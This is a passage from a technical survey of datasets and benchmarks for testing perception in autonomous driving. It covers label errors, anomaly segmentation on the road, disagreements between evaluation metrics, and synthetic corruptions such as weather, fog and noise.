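The finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one set. The test labels are secret, so researchers who want to compute a measure outside the official scores, such as the expected calibration error, have to use the 500 validation images. If they also need a calibration set, they must divide those 500 or give up some training images.

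Annotators used 30 classes, of which 19 count in the evaluation:

- **Surfaces and background:** road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, vegetation, terrain, sky
- **Street furniture:** pole, traffic light, traffic sign
- **People and vehicles:** person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle

The other 11 are rare classes, such as trailers and tunnels, and three catch-all classes grouped as "void". Void includes animals, luggage, movable trash bins and the backs of traffic signs. Void pixels do not count in training or scoring.

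Cityscapes cannot test whether a model notices unknown objects. If a dog lies in the road, a model gets the same score whether it labels those pixels "road" with 99% confidence or correctly assigns them low confidence. Later test sets put unknown objects on the road and score models on them.

Cityscapes also cannot show whether a model reads signs correctly. Its single traffic-sign class covers everything from stop signs to parking signs and reflector posts, so mistaking "stop" for "speed limit 60" does not count as an error.

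Researchers can test whether giving a model the 19 frames before the labelled one, which cover about 1.1 seconds, improves its prediction. But because only one frame is labelled, they cannot measure how often its predictions for the unlabelled frames were wrong, or whether its uncertainty fell appropriately as the car approached an object.

The images contain no snow, heavy rain or night scenes. Even in good weather, conditions affected the results. A network that Cordts and colleagues trained scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the recording year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. To check, they used the outside temperature, which the car had logged, as a stand-in for cloud. The score was 4.5 points higher on images from cold days and 0.9 points lower on those from warm days. This supports their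 explanation, but temperature also varies with the season and the hour, so a direct label for cloud would have been a better test. Researchers later added artificial fog and rain to copies of the images to cover worse weather.

### Rare conditions and few countries

The condition labels in BDD100K make it possible to separate two reasons why a model does worse at night. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 images and measured its mean average precision:

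| Training images | Tested on daytime images | Tested on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Night, dawn and dusk | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images lost 7 points on the others. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two domains, but even the best of the three training sets recovered only 2.4 of those points. This suggests that about a third of the loss came from distribution shift and the rest from dark images being harder to read. More night images in training would help with the first part but probably much less with the second.

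Datasets that include rare conditions often have too few examples of them to measure a low failure rate. Of the Waymo dataset's 202 validation scenes, 23 are at night. If a fault, such as reflections on a wet lens, appears in none of those 23, it could still ruin up to 12% of all night scenes (with 95% confidence).

Classifiers also do worse on rare objects. When Alibeigi and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the Zenseact signs, it got 93.4% right in the ten most common classes but 65.4% in the ten least common. These figures already exclude classes with fewer than ten signs in the validation set. The GTSRB team had removed the rarest classes from its dataset, which is one reason accuracies on GTSRB look so high.

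The six datasets also cover a narrow range of countries, and none includes India, Africa or South America. Huang and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures showing that 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries. Models transfer poorly even between rich countries. Yu and colleagues show examples in which a model trained on Cityscapes fails to recognize American traffic signs.

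### Missing labels and annotators' doubts

Testing a model against labels assumes that the labels are correct. Cordts and colleagues checked theirs by having 30 images labeled twice, by different annotators. The two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after removing pixels that either annotator had marked as void. These figures give little information about small objects, because roads and buildings fill most of each image. Always predicting the most common class at each position, without looking at the image, gives an IoU of 80% for road and 0% for traffic signs.

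Annotators had instructions to choose void when unsure. This keeps guesses out of the labels but also removes the pixels on which a model should be uncertain. The remaining pixels each have one class, with no record of whether the annotator hesitated.

Some objects in driving datasets also have no label at all. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) searched 1,497 KITTI images for pedestrians, of which the original labels contained 896. New annotators found 228 without a box and 156 with a badly fitting one, counting only people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. The study's headline figure, that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, uses a stricter standard of agreement among annotators. Under that standard, the same formula gives about 13% for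 people at least 40 pixels tall.

The group then extended the work to all objects in four datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*:

1. Annotators mark every object that might belong to a class, and others add what they missed.
2. Two annotators draw a box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 people choose a class for the box or answer "can't solve".

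A soft label records the share of people who gave each answer, so it keeps uncertainty that an ordinary single-class label leaves out. For example, if eight of 11 people see a pedestrian and three see a cyclist, the label is 73% pedestrian and 27% cyclist.

Relabeling increased the number of objects by 5.1% in Cityscapes and 60% in KITTI. Experts then reviewed 500 Cityscapes images and a sample of 600 from KITTI. They estimated that the original labels had missed 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, while the new labels missed 3.8% and 11.6%. The KITTI figures include the "don't care" regions, so they mostly reflect a decision about what to label rather than carelessness. For objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 80%, the missing boxes amount to 3.6% of the original labels in Cityscapes but only 2.4% in KITTI.

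The new labels changed scores a great deal. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in mean average precision when Penquitt and colleagues scored it against the new ones. It had probably learned to skip the distant and crowded objects that the original annotators had skipped. Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 because some of its apparent false alarms turned out to be real objects. It moved from fourth of six models to first on KITTI, although the study calls model rankings "largely stable".

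Missing labels also distort tests of uncertainty. Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are real. If 11% of real pedestrians have no label, and the detector finds these as often as the others, only about 80 of its detections will count as correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but it will look overconfident by about ten percentage points.

Researchers can use soft labels to compare a model's probabilities directly with annotators' uncertainty. Penquitt and colleagues found no correlation between a detector's average precision and how closely its probabilities matched the annotators' answers (r = −0.02), so a high detection score does not indicate that a detector captures this uncertainty well. The soft labels are also biased, because people tend to accept the class they are shown. In Cityscapes, this raised the probability of the suggested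 class by 6.1 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced the excess only to 5.5.

Other errors come from combining sensors. *AutoVDC* (2025), a paper on automatic label checking, reports 39 faulty annotations in its KITTI test images. Some are boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera, although the 3D data may contain them. A camera-based model should not be marked wrong for missing these objects.

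### What newer releases have repaired

The corrected labels for KITTI and Cityscapes fill many of the gaps in the originals, but producing them is expensive. In the 2025 study, a cheaper version of the method, in which people only judged whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. Software that searches for suspicious labels reduces the work, but in the same study it missed up to 66% of the errors.

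Other new datasets cover more places and situations. *nuReasoning* (2026) concentrates on rare driving situations. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) adds images of Indian traffic. Several models labeled the images first, and volunteers then worked only on complex scenes and those where the models had difficulty. But if all the models miss the same vehicle in a simple scene, their labels agree, and volunteers may never see the image.

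*BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset from the Indian city of Bhopal, includes a check of how consistent its labels are. Where two survey routes covered the same street, annotators labelled the same surfaces twice in separate batches. A comparison of the two sets of labels across 2.1 million points indicates that much of the remaining model error on ground and fencing comes from ambiguous labels, so even a very good model could not score perfectly on these classes. The comparison misses mistakes that both annotators made, and it leaves out the edges of objects, where the labels would probably differ most.

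## Test images with unknown objects on the road, from 2016

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes. For each pixel, its last layer outputs 19 raw numbers, called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The network therefore has to label a lost tyre or a cow as road, car, person or another of the 19 classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that labels a tiger "person" with high confidence.

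Researchers try to catch such errors by computing an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be high where the image shows no known class. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the highest probability is also low when two known classes look alike. Suppose a van gets logits of 10 for car, 10 for truck and 0 for everything else, while an unknown object gets 3 for road and 0 for everything else. The highest probability is 50% for the van and 53% for the unknown object, so the van gets the higher anomaly score. The highest logit is 10 for the van and only 3 for the unknown object, so a score based on it correctly rates the unknown object as more anomalous. In their large-scale tests, the highest logit worked better than the highest probability.

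Other methods train the network on examples of foreign objects, compare the image with a version rebuilt from the known classes, or measure how much the network's internal features differ from those of the training images.

Because nobody can label a pixel with its correct uncertainty, Blum and colleagues test whether a model's uncertainty is higher on unknown objects than on known ones. This checks only how the uncertainty ranks pixels, not whether it is calibrated.

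| Dataset | Year | Test data | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | 1,203 video frames | Real, 35 objects |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 2019 | 275 images | Real, from Lost and Found |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | 1,000 images | Pasted, 12 classes |
| StreetHazards | 2019 | 1,500 images | Simulated, 250 objects |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 2021 | 100 images | Real, 26 kinds |
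| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 2021 | 327 images | Real, 31 kinds |
| DriveOSS | 2026 | 3,759 lidar frames | Real, six categories |

### Lost and Found

In *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues cite a report that road debris caused 25,000 crashes a year in the United States. At the carmaker Daimler, they filmed 37 kinds of obstacle, including a pallet, a football and a toy car, in 13 street settings. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the location as the Stuttgart area, including housing areas, parking lots and industrial sites.

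The dataset has 112 sequences from a pair of cameras. The team labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, and gave each object an ID, which would also suit tests of obstacle segmentation in video. The training and test parts come from different places, and nine of the 35 test objects do not appear in the training part. (The paper lists 1,068 test frames, but later studies use 1,203.)

The detector that Pinggera and colleagues built compared the two camera views to decide whether a patch of the image lay flat like a road or stood up from it, and it could find objects 5 cm high at a distance of 20 metres. Because it did not use classes, it treated any object in the way as an obstacle, and the labelled hazards include children and bicycles. A network trained on Cityscapes is trained to recognize both. If it correctly recognizes a child as a person and gives those pixels a low anomaly score, the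 result counts as a miss. Chan and colleagues removed the images containing children or bicycles, along with some faulty labels, which left 1,043 test frames.

The original labels cover only the obstacles and a rough outline of the free road, so buildings, trees and everything else beside the road are unlabeled.

### Fishyscapes and StreetHazards

Blum and colleagues relabelled part of Lost and Found for their Fishyscapes benchmark. They marked the known background as well, removed the children and bicycles, and thinned out the repetitive sequences. They published 100 of these images and kept 275 hidden for testing.

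A second set, Fishyscapes Static, consists of Cityscapes images with objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, cut from ordinary photographs and pasted in at random sizes and positions. Mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image and birds in the upper half. Some backgrounds have artificial fog, so that a program cannot find the objects by comparing each image with the Cityscapes original. The set has 30 public and 1,000 hidden images.

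A third set, Fishyscapes Web, was to change every three months, with new objects from the internet. Entrants submitted programs instead of results, so Blum and colleagues could test each program on objects that were not in the benchmark when the program was finished.

In the first results, the softmax score reached an average precision of only 1.8% on the real images and 12.9% on the pasted ones. A random score would reach 0.3% and 2.5%, which are the shares of unknown pixels in the two sets. The best method for pasted objects, which measures how unusual a pixel's features are, reached 62.1% on them but only 4.3% on the real images.

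Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hard edges, light from the wrong side and odd orientation can give away pasted objects. A method could score well by detecting these signs of pasting, yet miss a real object such as a cow. For StreetHazards, they instead placed 3D models of foreign objects in the driving simulator CARLA and rendered the whole scene, so that the light and orientation match. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the test set has 1,500 images with 250 objects.

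Because the scenes are still artificial, Hendrycks and colleagues added BDD-Anomaly, a set of photographs. They removed all BDD100K images containing motorcycles, bicycles or trains from the training data and used them as the test set. Chan and colleagues consider three classes too few and the simulated images unrepresentative of real situations.

### What pasted objects measure

Blum and colleagues included the real images partly to expose methods that detect pasting, and they planned to improve the blending with each new edition of the web set. Between the March and June 2019 editions, they added motion blur, depth blur and glow effects, and changed how they adjusted the colours. The feature-based method that had led on pasted objects fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The softmax score barely changed, from 17.7% to 17.8%, and a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty rose from 52.1% to 54.7%.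 The June edition also had new objects, but harder objects should have lowered every method's score, so the feature-based method had probably responded in large part to traces of the pasting.

More recent methods raise a related problem, because many of them train on pasted objects. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, compare average precision on the small public parts of several benchmarks:

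| Method | Trains on pasted objects | Fishyscapes, pasted | Fishyscapes, real | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1% | 58.8% | 10.5% |
| RPL | Yes | 92.5% | 70.6% | 96.9% |
| RbA, standard version | No | 59.1% | 61.0% | – |
| RbA, with pasted objects | Yes | 75.5% | 70.8% | – |
| Yan and Elger's method | No | 65.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |

The columns are not directly comparable, since the real objects are much smaller than the pasted ones. The order of the methods within each column is more informative. PEBAL and RPL are almost equal on pasted objects but 86 points apart on the obstacle track, so their scores on pasted objects did not predict that one of them would fail there. Yan and Elger's method scores 27 points below both on pasted objects but beats both on the real Fishyscapes images.

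The two versions of RbA show that pasting is still useful for training. Adding pasted objects improved the result by 16 points on pasted test images and by 10 on real ones, so some of what the network learned was specific to pasting, but much of it carried over. Real objects are the better choice for testing.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues wanted more varied real images than those in Lost and Found. Their anomaly track has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with objects such as animals and unusual vehicles that fill between 0.5% and 40% of the image. An object counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, wherever it is in the image. Street lights, mountains and water are labeled void, so flagging them does not lower a method's score.

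The boundary between known and unknown objects is sometimes unclear; a rickshaw, for instance, might count as a car. The obstacle track avoids this question by treating everything on the road as an obstacle, whether or not the network was trained to recognize its class. Its 327 photographs show objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps in eight scenes in Switzerland and Germany, some of them at night or in snow. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues left them out of their experiments because they differ so much from the training data.

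The best method in the first evaluation, which had learned from foreign objects in other photographs, reached an average precision of 85.1% on the obstacle track. It did less well when scored on whole obstacles, missing 177 of 388 obstacle regions and reporting 158 false ones at a required overlap of 50%. All the methods had difficulty with small objects.

The small variety of objects also limits what we can conclude from a good score. Even if the 31 kinds of obstacle were a random sample of what lies on roads, a method that found all of them could still miss up to 9% of all kinds (with 95% confidence). For the nine new objects in Lost and Found, the figure is 28%.

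### Single objects, unfamiliar streets and lidar

Chan and colleagues count each connected region as one object, so two boxes that touch count as one. *OoDIS* (2024) adds a separate outline for every object to the images of Fishyscapes and both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. Separating objects is much harder than flagging their pixels. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 95.5% for pixels on the obstacle track but 41.7% for single objects. The figure for objects rises to 66.7% if an overlap of 50% is enough for a match.

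ISSU, a dataset from 2025, has its own large training set. Researchers can train on it and test on ISSU's test images (in-domain), or train on Cityscapes and test on the same images (cross-domain). The difference shows how much a method depends on familiar surroundings. Here are some of the results that Delić and colleagues give for road obstacles in the static part of the test:

| Method | AP, in-domain | AP, cross-domain | FPR95, in-domain | FPR95, cross-domain |
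|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 94.0% | 66.3% | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| RbA | 95.8% | 76.1% | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| SAFe | 95.8% | 93.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The three methods look equally good when tested in-domain, but in cross-domain tests UNO catches 95% of the obstacle pixels only if it also flags nine tenths of the normal pixels. The results for SAFe, which uses features from large pretrained networks, hardly change between the two settings. In-domain tests alone would therefore give a developer no reason to prefer SAFe.

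Most of these datasets also resemble Cityscapes in containing little bad weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticizes this and proposes ComsAmy, a benchmark with varied weather.

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) add varied weather and 3D data in *DriveOSS*. They recorded 52 scenes with a lidar scanner and six cameras in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, and labelled the individual lidar points in 12,661 frames. Some unknown objects, such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes, were already there, and the team placed others on or beside the road. The training scenes contain no unknown objects and come from different places than the test scenes. Only two of the 16 test sequences show rain and only two show snow, which is too few to separate the effects of weather and place.

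The results are far below those for camera images, with a best average precision of 12.6%. Yan and colleagues also tested each method as it would run in a car, with a threshold fixed in advance on other scenes. The most successful method, LIDO, reached an IoU of 1.1% for unknown objects. Its average IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because it labeled many points from those classes as unknown.

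### The road mask

On Lost and Found and the obstacle track, only pixels on the road count toward the score. This road mask limits the test to objects that a car might hit, and annotators don't have to decide whether every bench and bin beside the road is an unknown object. But a camera captures the whole scene, and the score excludes errors off the road, so a method that flags half of the trees gets the same score as one that flags none.

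de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, measured the effect. They took PixOOD, which compares image patches with typical patches of each known class, and built two versions with small pretrained networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They trained both on Cityscapes and scored them on the 1,203 test frames of Lost and Found, first with the road mask and then on the full frame.

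| Version | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | AP, full frame | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 1.81% | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 14.61% | 0.31% | 62.11% |

On the full frame, both versions score close to the 0.12% expected from random scoring. De Martino and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms beside the road and conclude that the usual protocol is too optimistic. They recommend full-frame tests, such as one with obstacles added to railway scenes.

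The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is doubtful. The study describes Lost and Found as completely labelled, but Pinggera and colleagues labelled only the obstacles and the free road. The full-frame test therefore presumably counts everything beside the road as normal, including objects unknown to the network.

Such objects cannot explain the whole collapse. Both tests contain the same obstacle pixels, so the threshold that catches 95% of them is also the same. According to Chan and colleagues, the labelled road makes up about 15% of the pixels. The DINOv2 version must therefore flag about 83% of all pixels beside the road. Most of these probably show buildings, trees and sky, which are classes it learned in training.

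The relabelled Fishyscapes images provide a check because their scored area includes the background and, according to Chan and colleagues, covers about 81% of the image. Delić and colleagues report that PixOOD reaches an average precision of 40.6% and an FPR95 of 8.9% on these images. That is much worse than 87% and 2%, but far from a collapse. Something particular to the new study, perhaps the smaller networks, probably made its full-frame results worse.

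A car could also apply its own mask. Delić and colleagues used a large segmentation model to even out the scores within each object and to suppress alarms on road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky. This raised PixOOD's average precision on the same Fishyscapes images from 40.6% to 73.1%. But the mask in the test comes from human labels, whereas a predicted mask can be wrong and hide a real obstacle. A fair test would score the detector together with the mask it uses.

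### Why average precision and FPR95 can disagree

Suppose a test has 100 obstacle pixels and 10,000 road pixels.

- **Method A** gives its highest scores to 90 obstacle pixels. The other ten belong to a grey tyre on grey asphalt, and 6,000 road pixels score higher than they do.
- **Method B** gives its highest scores to 200 pixels of a bright road marking, followed by all 100 obstacle pixels.

Method A finds 90% of the obstacle pixels without a false alarm, so its average precision is about 90%. To find 95%, it has to flag 6,000 of the 10,000 road pixels, so its FPR95 is 60%. Method B flags only 200 road pixels to find 95%, so its FPR95 is 2%. Its average precision is 19% because there are twice as many false alarms as obstacle pixels.

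A scores better on average precision, and B scores better on FPR95. A is the better choice if false alarms would make the car brake constantly, but it misses the tyre. B finds everything, and its developers might be able to filter out the road marking.

Such reversals are common in published results. The second pair below comes from *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025). The test for that pair is ADE-OoD, which includes general photographs as well as street scenes.

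| Test | Higher average precision | Lower FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle track, 2021 | Road inpainting: AP 52.6%, FPR95 47.1% | Image resynthesis: AP 37.2%, FPR95 4.7% |
| ADE-OoD, 2025 | RbA: AP 66.8%, FPR95 82.4% | DOoD: AP 63.0%, FPR95 36.5% |
| DriveOSS, 2026 | M4F3D with RbA: AP 12.6%, FPR95 100% | LIDO: AP 4.4%, FPR95 32.7% |

In the DriveOSS case, the method with the highest average precision has to flag every known point as unknown to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Official rankings also differ by metric. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) presents a method that came first in FPR95 on SegmentMeIfYouCan but fourth in average precision.

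### Results as of late 2026

These are the highest scores in recent papers. The Fishyscapes scores appear to come from the small public sets, because the scores listed beside them for older methods match those methods' scores on the public sets.

| Test | Best AP | Best FPR95 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 99.6% | 0.004% | Delić and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | 93.1% | 0.06% | *OoDDINO*, July 2025 |
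| Anomaly track | 96.3% | 2.0% | Delić and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Obstacle track | 95.5% | 0.04% | Delić and colleagues, September 2026 |
| ISSU, road obstacles, cross-domain | 93.8% | 1.7% | Delić and colleagues, September 2026 |
| ISSU, road anomalies, cross-domain | 56.4% | 16.9% (another method) | Delić and colleagues, September 2026 |
| DriveOSS, lidar points | 12.6% | 32.7% (another method) | Yan and colleagues, October 2026 |

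(The ISSU figures are for the static part of the test.)

The pixel scores on the older tests have little room left for improvement, and they don't measure speed. SAFe, which holds the record on the obstacle track, needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres. The small DINOv2 version of PixOOD processes 75 images per second on a computer built for vehicles and robots, though at a much lower resolution than in the Lost and Found test.

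## Artificial damage added to existing images, from 2017

Labelled images of fog, heavy snow or a dirty lens are scarce, so researchers began making them from existing test images with software. The method has five steps:

1. Take a model trained on clean images and a clean test set with known labels.
2. Apply one corruption, such as motion blur, to every test image at a fixed low strength.
3. Repeat at higher strengths, usually five in all.
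4. Keep the original labels, since a blurred stop sign is still a stop sign.
5. Score the model at each strength, and plot its accuracy and a measure of calibration, such as the ECE, against strength.

Every damaged image has a clean original, so any loss of accuracy between the two comes from the corruption. Images recorded in real rain differ from clear-weather images in their streets and traffic as well. The software also supplies condition labels, which most datasets lack. But applying fifteen corruptions at five strengths to the 500 Cityscapes validation images produces 37,500 images of the same 500 scenes.

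### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the standard form of this test. It introduced ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

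Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at strengths 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at strengths 1 to 5)

On foggy images, for example, AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% on average over the five strengths. ResNet-50, a newer network with 50 layers, misclassifies about 54.1% (worked back from its published score). Its corruption error for fog is therefore (5 × 54.1) / (5 × 81.9) = 0.66, or 66%. The model's overall score is the mean of its corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

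A model can get a good score by being more accurate on all images, damaged or not. The relative corruption error corrects for this by first subtracting each network's error rate on clean images, which is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative corruption error for fog is therefore (54.1 − 23.9) / (81.9 − 43.5) = 0.79.

| Network | Error, clean | Error, corrupted (average) | Increase | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
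|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 78.9% | 35.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61.0% | 37.1 points | 76.7% | 105.0% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but the damage reduces its accuracy slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the absolute error rate matters more than the drop in accuracy.

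They also discourage training on the test corruptions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. Developers can use four extra corruptions to tune a model, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

### Two million traffic signs from 38,446 crops

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, had already applied the idea to traffic signs. They took video from the Belgian dataset BelgiumTS, added video of a virtual city built with a game engine, and damaged both with the visual-effects program Adobe After Effects. There are 12 kinds of damage at five levels:

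- **Weather and light:** rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure
- **Camera and transmission:** lens blur, Gaussian blur, dirty lens, noise, loss of colour, codec errors (which displace parts of the picture)

The dataset has 2,206,106 cropped images of 14 types of sign. Each real crop has 61 versions, one clean and 60 damaged. Each simulated crop has 56, because the simulated video has no haze. The images therefore come from 10,626 real and 27,820 simulated crops. The real crops come from only four drives, cut into 49 short sequences.

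Temel and colleagues trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 clean real crops and tested them on all 60 damaged versions of 3,334 other crops. Codec errors reduced accuracy the most, by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. Severe blur and overexposure reduced every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening reduced accuracy by only a few percent because the classifiers normalized the brightness of each image first.

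Adding damaged simulated signs to the training set improved accuracy on damaged real signs in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and corruption, though the average gain per classifier was at most 2.9%. Accuracy in haze mostly rose too, even though none of the added images had haze. Temel and colleagues point out that their haze effect shares operations with their blur and overexposure effects. A model can therefore do well on an "unseen" corruption because it was trained on a similar one.

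### The video version

The crops come from CURE-TSD, a set of 5,733 videos with 300 frames each. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) describe the dataset and the competition they held with it in 2017. They labelled the signs in every frame, so researchers can also use the videos to test methods that combine successive images.

Nineteen teams took part. The winning system found 32% of the signs, and 55% of its detections were correct. Across the four best systems, severe damage reduced recall by an average of 0.28 and precision by 0.17.

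The competition's training videos contained the same kinds of damage as its test videos, which the later rule against training on the test corruptions would have forbidden. The winning team trained one network to recognize the kind of damage and used a separate detector for each kind. The results therefore show how well systems handle kinds of damage included in their training, and the systems still missed most of the signs.

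Temel and colleagues also compared results on the real and the simulated videos. The rank correlation was 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision, and they conclude that simulator tests can predict robustness in similar real-world conditions. But both sets of videos contain the same software-made rain and snow, so the comparison shows that the background matters little and doesn't test whether the artificial rain acts like real rain.

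### Worst cases within fixed bounds

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) set a bound for each disturbance to GTSRB images, such as a rotation of up to 15 degrees, and searched for any version within it that the network misread. This test is stricter than measuring average accuracy at a given strength. The robustness score is the share of images for which they found no misread version. Since the search can miss failures, the true share may be lower.

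They tested two networks, one pretrained on ImageNet (99.0% accurate on clean signs) and a smaller one trained only on GTSRB (97.4%). Both were at least 93.9% accurate on images altered by Gaussian noise, rotation, or uniform changes in brightness or hue. Training for both included rotated and recoloured images, which probably helped.

Scores were lower on more realistic versions of the disturbances. They fell sharply when some parts of a sign could brighten while others darkened, as happens with reflections and patchy sunlight, and were very low for a single sticker placed anywhere on the sign.

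Accuracy on undamaged images predicted some of these results poorly. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, about half of the images remained safe for the smaller network, but almost none did for the more accurate one. However, this disturbance is more like a deliberate attack than the effects of weather.

### Street scenes and noise

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes and called the result Cityscapes-C. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell by two thirds, from 36.4% on clean images to 12.2% on corrupted ones. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same detector kept half of its average precision. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger on Cityscapes because it contains many small objects.

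Training the detector on both the original images and copies repainted in the style of random artworks raised its score on corrupted images to 17.2% and left its score on clean images almost unchanged at 36.3%. The repainting replaces surface texture, so the detector has to rely more on shape.

For segmentation, Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, considered the ImageNet-C corruptions not realistic enough and added their own. Their noise is stronger in dark areas, as in real cameras, and their lens blur comes from optical design software and increases towards the edges of the image. These are the average IoU scores of two networks on Cityscapes:

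| Corruption | DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| Fog | 64.1% | 67.9% |
| Snow | 18.8% | 12.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Realistic noise | 50.2% | 29.7% |

(The noise scores cover only the three lowest strengths.)

The realistic versions did much less harm than the simple ones. Simple corruptions may exaggerate the danger, or Kamann and Rother may have chosen milder strengths for the realistic versions. Without a common scale of strength, it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

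### Fog computed from distance

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern that takes no account of distance. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used distance to make a more realistic version, Foggy Cityscapes. For each pixel, they compute

foggy colour = clear colour × t + fog colour × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βℓ).

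Here ℓ is the distance in metres from the camera to the object, β is the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Visibility, the distance at which t falls to 5%, is 2.996/β.

Suppose a dark car with a brightness of 40 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 100, both about 50 metres away, and the fog has a brightness of 200. With β = 0.02, t = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. The car then appears at 40 × 0.37 + 200 × 0.63 ≈ 141 and the wall at 163. The contrast between them shrinks from 60 to 22, or 37% of its original value. At 10 metres, 82% of the contrast would remain.

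Michaelis and colleagues ran their Faster R-CNN, trained on clear images, at three of the five fog densities:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | – | 100% | 36.4% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 30.2% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 25.1% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 18.7% |

The scale of strength has a physical unit here, so a developer can compare the results with the visibility on a real foggy day.

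Measuring the distances is the difficult part. Cityscapes provides estimates from two cameras, but these have large holes and errors. To fill the holes, Sakaridis and colleagues divide the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treat each as a flat surface. They give a patch without reliable distances the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. If this goes wrong, a signpost may get as much fog as the building behind it.

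*SynFog* (2024), a fog dataset, still finds gaps and abrupt jumps in the fog of Foggy Cityscapes, and renders its own scenes instead. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) presents Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, a revised version that uses the outlines of labelled objects to keep the edges cleaner. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where every distance is known exactly.

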